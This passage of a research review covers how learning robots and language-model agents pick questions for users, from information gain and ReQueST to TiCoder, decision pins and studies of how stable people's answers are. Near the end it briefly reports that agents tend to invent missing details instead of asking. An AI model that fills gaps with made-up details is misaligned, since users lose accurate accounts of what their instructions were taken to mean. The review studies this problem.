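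Volume removal had nevertheless worked well in practice. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the search, which usually stops at a question better than similar ones but not the best by this criterion. A more thorough search could therefore have produced worse questions.

### Subtracting the person's uncertainty

Bıyık and colleagues replaced volume removal with *information gain*:

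gain = H(answer | question) − expected H(answer | question, reward)

H is the entropy of the answer, from 0 bits if it is certain to 1 bit if it is a coin toss. The first term measures how unsure the learner is about what the person will answer. The second measures how uncertain the answer would still be if the learner knew the person's reward function, averaged over the reward functions that remain possible. The rule subtracts the second term because a random answer reveals nothing about the person's reward. Ordinary uncertainty sampling does not separate the learner's uncertainty from the person's.

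Suppose again that the passenger is equally likely to be cautious or in a hurry, and that the learner asks, "Do you prefer the first drive?" The three pairs of drives in the table differ only in how reliably the answer matches the passenger's real preference.

| Pair of drives | Answers that match the preference | First term | Second term | Gain | Volume removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly different | 100% | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit | ½ |
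| Slightly different | 90% | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits | ½ |
| Indistinguishable | 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits | ½ |

The learner's prediction of the answer is equally uncertain in all three cases, and volume removal scores them the same. Information gain ranks the clearly different pair first and gives the indistinguishable pair a score of zero.

The household robot can get a more useful answer by moving its two options apart. If its owner likes a speed less the further it is from their favourite, a choice between 2 and 8 metres per second splits the range at 5, just as a choice between 4.9 and 5.1 does. Suppose the reward falls by one point for every metre per second of distance from the favourite speed. Someone whose favourite is 3 then picks 4.9 over 5.1 only 55 per cent of the time, but picks 2 over 8 about 98 per cent of the time. Averaged over all favourite speeds, the robot gains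 about 0.76 bits from asking about 2 and 8, compared with about 0.007 from asking about 4.9 and 5.1. This doesn't work for a question that shows a single blended digit, because the image itself has to lie near the boundary.

How well the rule works depends on how accurately it models the person, as Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge. In their model, a choice is easy whenever the two rewards are far apart. A passenger comparing a car that weaves between lanes with one that stops in the middle of the road might dislike both and struggle to say which is worse, even if the features differ greatly. The model also doesn't account for persistent mistakes.

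### What people thought of the questions

Bıyık and colleagues first compared the two criteria on four simulated tasks, with 100 simulated users for each. Information gain learned the reward function faster on all four. Its questions also led to far fewer wrong answers than those from volume removal, but only slightly fewer than pairs picked at random. Much of the difficulty therefore came from volume removal choosing pairs that were harder than average.

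They then recruited 15 people for simulations of driving and of tossing an object into a basket, and 12 people for a reaching task with a real Fetch robot. In each task, participants answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced each one, and rated how easy each choice was from 1 to 7. Participants rated the questions chosen by information gain significantly easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). In the two simulations, they also reported significantly fewer indistinguishable pairs among those questions.

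At the end of the simulations, each participant compared two trajectories, each optimised for the reward function that one of the methods had learned. Participants significantly preferred the one from information gain (p < 0.05). This preference is better evidence than the ease ratings, because easy questions might have taught the learner little. But the participants had ranked the features by importance before they started, to help them answer consistently. People who hadn't thought about what they wanted might find even clearly different pairs hard to judge.

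Another version of the method lets people decline to choose by answering "About Equal". A number δ represents the smallest difference in reward that they can perceive. With δ set to 1, the model gives "About Equal" a probability of 46 per cent when the rewards are equal and 10 per cent when they differ by 3. In simulations, the option reduced the number of wrong answers. The learner also gained information from the "About Equal" answers on three of the four tasks, as Yan and colleagues' learner did from abstentions.

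Bıyık and colleagues also proposed subtracting a penalty from each question's expected gain, based for example on the time it takes to answer. The robot stops asking when even the best question scores below zero. The penalty can also favour pairs that differ mainly in one feature, such as two drives alike except for their speed, since people may find these easier to interpret.

Other researchers changed how people answer. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) replaces the choice with a slider that shows how strongly a person prefers one trajectory. It reports better learning in a driving simulation. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) adds questions about individual features to the comparisons. The learner needed fewer questions in simulation, and a laboratory study then tested the method on people's preferred driving styles.

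### Useful questions about plausible behaviour

The simulators in these studies already contained the rules of motion. A robot in a less familiar setting has to learn from data how its surroundings behave, and a search for informative questions can then exploit mistakes in what it has learned. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, deal with this by making the learner weigh usefulness against plausibility. Their method, ReQueST, first records a robot acting at random and trains a model to predict what follows each action. It then searches for the trajectory τ that maximises

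J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

Here J is the question's usefulness, p is the trajectory's probability under the model, and λ sets the weight on plausibility. Suppose one trajectory, in which a car vanishes from its lane and reappears beside the road, has a usefulness of 0.9 and a probability of one in a million. Another, in which the car steers off the road, has a usefulness of 0.6 and a probability of one in a hundred. When λ is 0, the learner selects the first for its question. When λ is 0.1, the scores are −0.48 and 0.14, so it selects the second.

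The probability p covers the starting state and the consequences of each action, but not how often anyone would choose those actions. A reckless manoeuvre therefore carries no penalty for being reckless, as long as the car moves as the model predicts.

In every round, ReQueST creates one question with each of four versions of J. The first targets behaviour on which several reward models disagree. The second targets behaviour with a high predicted reward, to catch cases where that prediction is wrongly high. The third targets behaviour with a low predicted reward, to supply examples of danger, and the fourth targets behaviour unlike anything in earlier questions. In a car-racing game, these searches produced, respectively, a car slowing down at the edge of the road, a car driving along the road and turning, a car leaving the road as fast as possible, and a car standing still.

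Reddy and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. In the first, the learner had to recognise handwritten digits. In the other two, the user labelled each step of a trajectory as good, unsafe or neutral.

| Task | Change between training and test | Best weight on plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Training on 5 to 9, test on 0 to 4 | Intermediate |
| Reaching a goal on a map while avoiding a trap | Robot starts in the opposite corner, near the trap | Zero |
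| Car-racing game | None | Highest |

At the highest setting, the search chooses only the actions, and the model predicts everything that follows. In the racing game, the ordinary formula had produced incomprehensible trajectories even when λ was high. So instead of simply using a very large λ, Reddy and colleagues started each trajectory from a real state and limited every later state to mixtures of the model's own predictions.

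Unrealistic questions helped where the test differed from the training, since realistic ones would have resembled situations the learner had already seen. Reddy and colleagues designed the map task to favour a weight of zero, and they tried only the two extreme weights on it. When they tested the digit and map learners under the same conditions as in training, ReQueST did no better than methods that asked about real behaviour, and sometimes did worse.

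No people answered questions in any of these experiments. As in Baum and Lang's tests of 1990, a program answered every invented question. The simulated user for the map checked whether a position lay inside the goal or the trap. The one for the digits was a classifier that had been trained on all the labelled images and could label any blend. Reddy and colleagues suggest that a high weight suits the racing game partly because users may find strange trajectories hard to interpret, but their experiment had no human users. If people had answered, the best weights would probably have been higher, at least for the digits.

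### Accidents that never happen

Reddy and colleagues' main argument for invented behaviour is safety. A robot has to crash before a person can judge a real crash, but a person can judge an imagined one without any damage. On the map, their learner correctly classified every unsafe state without entering one, and the finished robot never fell into the trap. Under the methods that asked about real behaviour, the robot hardly ever reached the trap during training because it started far away. Those methods learned to recognise none of the unsafe states, and their robots failed 75 per cent of the time.

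Inventing behaviour was easy in this test because the researchers had programmed the rules of motion by hand, and each question showed a single jump from the starting corner to any point on the map. The learner could therefore ask about the trap without having encountered it. A model that learns from data may depict an accident badly if the data contain none. Random exploration can supply examples, but the robot may have real accidents while collecting them. Reddy and colleagues reply that the robot takes this risk only once, because the same model can serve many later tasks. They also suggest training the model on safe demonstrations by experts and on records of past failures.

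Invented behaviour can also reveal errors in the rewards a robot has learned to predict. In the map task, the early examples contained neutral positions in the lower left and good ones inside the goal, further up and to the right. From these, the learner predicted that positions even further in that direction would be better still. Its search for behaviour with a high predicted reward therefore produced a question about the far corner. The simulated user labelled that corner neutral, and the learner corrected the error before any robot had acted on it.

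Some invented situations are easy to understand but hard to judge. Reddy and colleagues use the trolley problem, in which a driver can let a tram hit several people or divert it towards one. In ordinary cases, where one track is empty or the current track has fewer people on it, someone who wants the fewest deaths agrees with someone who refuses to redirect harm. The learner can tell these views apart only by asking about the dilemma, and a person who holds neither view firmly may not have a stable answer. People may be unable to evaluate behaviour at all in tasks such as managing public transport or planning a long course of drugs, so Reddy and colleagues suggest combining ReQueST with methods that help users assess complex behaviour.

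### Questions from a robot called Simon

A robot can ask about its behaviour without showing a whole trajectory. Cakmak and Thomaz (2012), in *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, compared three kinds of question. In a *label query*, the robot performs a motion and asks whether it is correct. In a *demonstration query*, it asks the person to show what to do from a certain position. In a *feature query*, it asks whether some aspect of the task matters or may vary. Eighteen people taught a humanoid robot called Simon to pour cereal, add salt and pour a soft drink. They guided its arm through each skill twice, then answered two scripted questions about that skill.

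| Kind of question | Example | Ranked easiest | Ranked smartest | Time to ask | Time to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | "Can I pour cereal like this?" | 10 people | 3 people | 14.1 s | 3.3 s |
| Demonstration | "Can you show me how to add salt from here?" | 3 people | 2 people | 7.4 s | 24.1 s |
| Feature | "Can I pour at different heights?" | 5 people | 13 people | 9.6 s | 7.2 s |

The preference for feature queries as the smartest was statistically significant, but the differences in ease were not. Each kind of question always went with the same skill, so some of the differences may come from the skills. Answers to feature queries took longer on average, partly because a few people didn't understand the robot and needed to hear the question again. Without those cases, the average was 4.1 seconds, close to the time for a label query. Label queries took longest to ask because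 Simon had to perform the whole motion.

One of the two label queries showed a correct way of pouring cereal that none of the participants had demonstrated, probably because the arm was hard to guide into that position. The invented behaviour let the robot learn about an option that people would not have shown it. The other query showed Simon tipping the box too early. Performing that motion with a full box would spill the cereal, which asking about an imagined trajectory would avoid.

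People favour feature queries when they are the learners. In a separate experiment, 12 people watched videos of simple tasks and could ask the experimenter anything except what the tasks were for. Each person asked roughly 41 questions, 82 per cent of them about features. Such questions would be harder for a robot to generate, because it may represent a task with quantities that have no everyday name. Cakmak and Thomaz suggest that it could act out the feature instead, as Simon did by holding the bottle at several heights.

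*Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners* (Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz, 2010) compared a robot that asked a question at every turn with one that asked only under certain conditions and one that waited for permission. In their later paper, Cakmak and Thomaz report that people in this study disliked a constant stream of questions and sometimes ignored ones they considered bad.

People can give misleading answers even to easy questions. Nearly all of Simon's teachers answered the label queries with a plain yes or no. One teacher said yes to a way of pouring cereal, but later wrote in the questionnaire that it would work only with a full box. Some teachers left out such details because they doubted the robot would understand them.

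## Agents that ask users about invented cases

An *agent* built on a language model carries out tasks for a user, and it can ask its questions in plain words. Suppose a manager tells an agent to approve meals on business trips up to $75 a day, and an employee claims $90 for Monday and $40 for Tuesday. Monday is over the limit if it applies to each day, but the trip is within the limit if it applies to the daily average, which is $65. The agent can invent this claim before any employee submits one, ask the manager about it, and apply the answer to similar claims later.

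### Finding a case that separates two readings

The agent starts with several readings of its instructions and looks for a case where they lead to different decisions. It describes that case to the user and drops the readings that the user's answer contradicts. A claim for $50 on each day would not help the agent choose between two readings that both allow it.

With computer code, a program can do this search by running each reading and comparing the results. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list of numbers. For the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one reading keeps a single 2 and returns 1, 2, 3, 4. Another removes every number that occurs more than once and returns 1, 3, 4. A user who sees both results can say which one they meant.

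*LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) describes and tests TiCoder, a system that has a language model write several candidate programs and several tests. Each test consists of an input and a proposed output. TiCoder runs every program on every test and scores each test by dividing the number of programs that pass or the number that fail, whichever is smaller, by the other. A test that splits five programs three to two scores 2/3, and one that splits them four to one scores 1/4. The user sees the highest-scoring test first and says whether the proposed output is right, and TiCoder discards the programs whose behavior conflicts with the user's answer. This is close to query by committee, with the programs as the committee.

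TiCoder has no question to ask if all the candidate programs are based on the same reading of the request. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (Mitsui, 2026) cites earlier evidence that repeated attempts by the same model tend to share a reading. In Mitsui's method, the model therefore names a point that the request leaves open, such as what a function for the volume of a sphere should do with a negative radius. It then writes two short programs that differ on that point and looks for an input that separates them. A radius of −2 works, because one program reports an error and the other returns −33.51. The user picks one of the two results, and the system stores the input and the chosen result as a "decision pin", which serves as both an instruction for writing later code and a test of that code.

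### Understanding a question without having an answer

The expense agent could also ask about an employee who has a $60 dinner in Tokyo on Tuesday, flies across the Pacific overnight, lands in Los Angeles on Tuesday afternoon and has another $60 dinner. Together the dinners exceed the daily limit if "day" means a calendar date, but each is within the limit if it means a day of travel. A manager whose staff never leave the country can understand the question and still have no opinion. They may answer "approve" just to get on with their work, and the agent then bases a rule on that answer.

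The comparison with Lang and Baum's result is only an analogy, but part of it is close. Like the 1992 query learner, the agent picks a question because its candidate rules give different answers, and that difference doesn't show whether the person has a view. The agent also cannot tell a considered answer from an arbitrary one if both are just the word "approve".

The analogy fails in other respects. Lang and Baum's participants often couldn't tell what they were looking at, whereas the manager can explain the answer, object to the question or ask what prompted it. The manager also has the authority to make a policy by stating it, while a person who calls a blur a 5 doesn't make it one. Mitsui chose programming decisions that have no correct answer until somebody supplies one. In such cases an arbitrary answer does no harm if the user would be content with either result, but it does harm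 if the user would decide differently when the case actually came up.

An answer about one case can also affect others. Mitsui tested pins on tasks where the models would otherwise have followed the opposite reading. The resulting programs matched the pin on its own input in all 210 attempts. In a further test, all 95 programs also followed the pin's reading on a second input that the pin did not mention. A user with a firm view would want this, but a casual answer would presumably affect other cases just as much.

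### Showing programmers a test

Fakhoury and colleagues tried TiCoder with 15 programmers from industry and universities. Each did three tasks, with a different assistant for each. The first assistant showed five programs. The other two asked about two tests before showing the programs that remained. In every task, the programmer had to decide which program, if any, was correct.

| Assistant | Correct decisions | Reported mental load (0 to 100) | Average time |
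|---|---|---|---|
| Shows five programs | 40% | 45.5 | 328 seconds |
| Asks whether a proposed output is right | 84% | 28.0 | 284 seconds |
| Asks the user to supply the output | 64% | 29.5 | 254 seconds |

The improvement from 40 to 84 per cent was statistically significant, and so was the reduction in mental load for both kinds of question. The improvement to 64 per cent and the differences in time were not significant.

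One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Everyone who saw 0 as the proposed output agreed with it, but half of those who had to supply the output wrote 3. So people may agree with a proposed answer they would not have given themselves. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that participants might not have noticed that 3 was wrong if the assistant had proposed it. Proposed outputs are often wrong. In *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), an earlier paper on TiCoder, the first test matched the intended behaviour for 61 per cent of the tasks in one collection and 73 per cent in another.

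A single wrong answer makes TiCoder discard every correct program, so Fakhoury and colleagues consider it essential that users can skip a question. Users can also answer "undefined", which makes TiCoder discard nothing, for example when a test passes −4 to a square root function that handles only positive numbers.

These results are good evidence that concrete cases help people check code. They are weak evidence about users who have no view on the right answer, because the researchers chose the tasks, explained what each program should do and encouraged questions about it. Every test therefore had a right answer that the participants could work out. The larger trials used a correct program in place of a human user. When it supplied the outputs, accuracy rose by an average of about 46 percentage points within five questions, which Fakhoury and colleagues describe as an upper bound for real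 users.

### Articles, stolen bread and email addresses

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) studied questions about people's own preferences and beliefs, which nobody else could answer correctly, in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*. They recruited 388 people for three subjects: which online articles a person would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which strings of characters look like valid email addresses. Each person spent up to five minutes on one subject using one method. The participants then judged a set of test cases, and GPT-4 predicted their judgments from what they had written earlier.

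GPT-4 also asked the questions, in one of three forms. It wrote edge cases for the person to label, asked yes-or-no questions about general preferences, or asked open questions such as what hobbies the person had. The instructions for edge cases called for the most informative case it could produce and gave the example of a starving person who steals bread that would otherwise go to waste. They did not require the cases to be likely. For comparison, other participants described their preferences in writing without being asked any questions. For articles only, two more groups labelled real examples, either picked at random or chosen for variety.

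Li and colleagues scored each method by how much it raised the probability that GPT-4 gave to the person's actual judgments, with extra credit for early gains. Open questions beat all the older methods for articles and email addresses, and did about as well as written descriptions for the stolen bread. For email addresses, edge cases were the only kind of question that led to significantly better predictions of people's judgments than no conversation. The researchers tested the three kinds of question for significance against the older methods but not against each other, so the study doesn't establish whether edge cases are better or worse than open questions. By the end of the five minutes, many of the advantages over older methods were no longer significant.

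People generally found it less demanding to label edge cases or answer yes-or-no questions than to write a description. The descriptions also left out more than their writers realised, and invented cases can expose such gaps in time to fill them. On a scale from 1 to 7, people who described their taste in articles rated how fully they had covered it at 5.3 on average, but at 3.9 after seeing the test cases. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one that ended in ".edu".

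The model can also misinterpret a sincere answer. One participant answered "no" when asked whether an email address should contain a full stop after the @ sign, and later accepted an address that had one. The "no" could have meant that a full stop is optional, in which case the two answers agree, though Li and colleagues treat the first answer as noise. The newer GPT-4o interpreted the "no" to mean that the person would reject such addresses, while GPT-4 did not.

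Participants could decline questions that were too broad or made them uncomfortable, but Li and colleagues do not report how often they did, or whether the edge cases seemed realistic. The researchers also collected each person's test judgments only once, so a judgment about a bread theft would have counted as the correct answer even if the person had no settled view on it.

### Asking the same person again

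Studies of kidney allocation show how much people's answers vary when they judge the same invented case more than once. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reports two studies in which people chose which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Some pairs were repeated in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the second study, which recruited 82 people, participants chose the same patient more than 99 per cent of the time when the choice was uncontroversial. For three controversial pairs, they made their more frequent choice 86 to 88 per cent of the time.

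Most of the disagreement on these pairs was between people rather than between one person's repeated answers. Answers to one pair split 53 to 47, yet individuals gave their usual answer 86 per cent of the time. An agent that serves one user can therefore learn something even from a controversial case, though the user might answer differently next week.

Asking people to confirm each choice immediately would not have caught many of the changes. After each choice in that study, a window showed participants which patient was about to get the kidney and let them go back. They went back in fewer than 2 per cent of trials for any of the repeated pairs.

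*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with more people and analysed 404 who had completed at least three sessions. On average, they changed their answers to repeated cases about 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the case. The researchers also fitted a simple model to each person's other choices and used it to estimate how close each repeated pair was to that person's decision boundary. Answers were less stable near the boundary, which is where an agent's questions tend to fall as it learns. Some of the changes may reflect second thoughts that an agent ought to follow, while others probably come from tiredness or inattention, and an agent can't tell which from the changed answer alone.

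These patients were invented but mostly believable. Boerstler and colleagues included one impossible patient, who would lose a decade of life by receiving the kidney, to check that participants were paying attention. The case could serve as a check because its answer was obvious. Realistic cases can also be hard to answer, so realism is only a rough guide to whether the user has a settled answer, which is what matters to the agent.

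### How often agents ask far-fetched questions

Nobody seems to have measured directly how often agents ask their users about implausible cases, or how reliable the answers are. The closest figures come from research with other aims.

Mitsui had a language model draft programming tasks, each with one open decision and an input that exposed it. Of the 64 drafts that passed the automatic checks, a review rejected 14 (22 per cent), ten as contrived and four because the input broke a condition stated in the task. But the drafts were written for a benchmark, and no user had to answer them. "Contrived" also covered several faults. Four of the ten contradicted themselves, and only two relied on conventions without any basis, such as returning 1 after joining an empty set of items.

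*SchemeArena* (2026) reports human ratings of 40 model-written scenarios for testing agents, on a scale from 1 to 4. The settings scored 3.83 for plausibility and the roles 3.88. Scores were lower for whether the task could be solved (2.70) and whether the tools suited it (2.93). If questions to users follow the same pattern, a far-fetched case may have a convincing setting but a fault in its details that a busy reader could easily miss.

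Current research more often finds that models ask too few questions. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that language models recognise ambiguity but rarely ask about it. *AgentAbstain* (2026) summarises one test in which ten models consistently asked for too little clarification, and another in which agents tended to make up missing details instead of asking. An agent that never asks about the meal limit will still apply one of the two readings, and the manager may not notice which.

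Simulated users can't establish how real people respond to strange questions. In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026), a language model writes cases that comply with one version of a policy and violate another, and other models judge them in the roles of various stakeholders. This makes it easy to find wording that people might read differently. But *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026) found that models gave different reasons than people did even when they made the same choice, and that describing the simulated person in more detail did not reliably help. Li and colleagues could use simulated people to predict which methods would work best for real people when the subject was articles or email addresses, but not when it was the stolen bread, where people were perhaps least likely to have a ready answer.

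### What an answer is worth

A question about a rare case can still be worth asking if a mistake would be expensive. The value of a correct answer per 1,000 claims is the number of those claims it affects, times the chance that the agent would otherwise decide them wrongly, times the cost of each error. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| Invented case | Claims affected per 1,000 | Chance of error without asking | Cost of an error | Value of a correct answer |
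|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending above the limit one day and below it the next | 40 | 0.5 | $50 | $1,000 |
| Two dinners on the same date after a Pacific flight | 0.01 | 0.5 | $50 | $0.25 |
| Dinner for a foreign official, which might break a bribery law | 0.01 | 0.5 | $1 million | $5,000 |

If interrupting the manager costs $2 of their time, asking about the flight pays for itself only after 8,000 claims. The case of the official is just as rare, but asking about it is worth more than asking the everyday question. The manager probably also has a settled answer, such as refusing the claim and calling a lawyer.

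The figures in the table hold only if the user's answer is certain to be correct. If the user may be wrong too, the agent gains only the difference between its own chance of error and the user's. If there is a 14 per cent chance that the user won't give their usual answer, as with the most contested kidney pairs, the question about the official is worth 0.01 × (0.5 − 0.14) × $1 million, or $3,600. If the user answers at random, the question is worth nothing, however high the stakes.

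An agent that can hold a payment can also wait to ask until the case occurs. For the uneven spending, waiting would mean 40 interruptions per 1,000 claims and cost $80, so it is better to ask once in advance. For the flight and the official, waiting costs an average of two cents per 1,000 claims, and the manager would see a real claim with all its details. Asking about the official in advance is worth thousands of dollars only if the agent might otherwise fail to recognise the case or be unable to stop in time. A robot about to crash can't stop to ask, which is why Reddy and colleagues wanted theirs to ask about dangerous states beforehand.

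Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, built a similar calculation into an agent. The value of a question *q* is

value(q) = expected result after the answer − expected result of acting now − cost of asking

The agent asks the question with the highest value and stops when no question has a value above zero. In tests on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, this method did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. It assumes the user has a true intent that the answers help reveal. In principle the formula, like information gain, gives no value to a question that the user would answer at random. But the agent relies on a language model to predict the answers and work out what they imply, and a model that treats every answer as evidence of the user's intent will overrate such a question.

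The burden of a question also depends on what else the user has to do. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one user. Each agent can search old records for the missing information, ask the user, or continue with work that doesn't depend on it. An agent with other work to do may do better to ask early, because the user can answer while it works. In 864 simulated cases, coordinating the agents' questions reduced total costs by an average of 18 to 31 per cent compared with three common rules for when to ask. The model treats every answer as correct, so it can't be used to measure any harm from a badly chosen question beyond the time it takes.

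### Designing the question

The simplest precaution is to take cases from the user's own history. A history of 1,000 claims should include about 40 with uneven spending, and the agent could check how the manager decided those before asking anything. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), an interview study of manipulative chatbot behaviour, likewise based its scenarios on real incidents, limited them to situations that a typical user could face and avoided edge cases. Like any pool of real examples, however, a user's history can lack rare cases. If a dinner with a foreign official occurs once in 100,000 claims, the chance that 1,000 past claims include one is only about 1 per cent.

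Changing one detail of a real case lets the agent cover slightly more situations. The agent could ask whether the manager would still have approved last month's dinner if the guest had been an official. The manager already knows the other details, and a different answer shows that the guest's job matters. As with other local edits, though, one change can produce a case that is absurd or hard for the user to decide. The kidney studies also give no clear reason to expect more stable answers when two cases are similar. In the easiest pairs that Keswani and colleagues repeated, the patients differed in all eight respects, but seven of the eight differences favoured the same patient.

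A user should also be able to reply "this would not happen" or "I can't say". Both are abstentions and neither should create a rule, but the agent should respond to them differently. If the manager can't say, the question remains open, and the agent should hold any such claim that arrives. If the manager thinks the case would not happen, the agent can stop asking about similar ones. If such a claim arrives anyway, the agent should still hold it, at least when an error would be expensive. The main risk is that people use these replies to avoid questions they could answer with a little thought, and nobody has measured how often they would.

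An agent can learn more by asking users for their reasons. "Approve it, because the tax office counts days of travel" settles many other claims, while "approve it, I suppose" suggests that the manager has no firm view. A reason takes longer to give, and it may not match the person's own decisions, as with the participant who wanted addresses to end in ".com" or "co.uk". General rules can also be applied to cases they shouldn't cover. In one of Mitsui's tests, the models had one rule to preserve the type of number that a function received and another to reject invalid input. Both models then rejected 3.5 as invalid, although the first rule was meant to allow it. When Mitsui asked the models to look for rules that conflicted with the first, neither found the problem in five attempts. Running the function on 3.5 revealed it immediately. An agent could check a user's reason the same way, by working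 out what it implies for an ordinary case and asking the user whether that is right.

For a high-stakes decision, the agent could ask again on another day, since people in the kidney study rarely changed an answer on the spot. It could also mark each stored answer as hypothetical and show it to the user when the first real case arrives. Some coding tools already store users' answers. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) describes one that keeps a programmer's answers in a "Decision Bank" and writes tests from them. In a user study, five participants compared the tests with the stored answers to check that the tool had interpreted them correctly, but participants overall rarely read the tests as closely as the researchers had expected. A review, *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), also suggests asking the developer when the intended behaviour is unclear and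 keeping the answers with the tests. It does not settle how many interruptions are justified, and proposes comparing a few targeted questions with asking the developer to approve every test.
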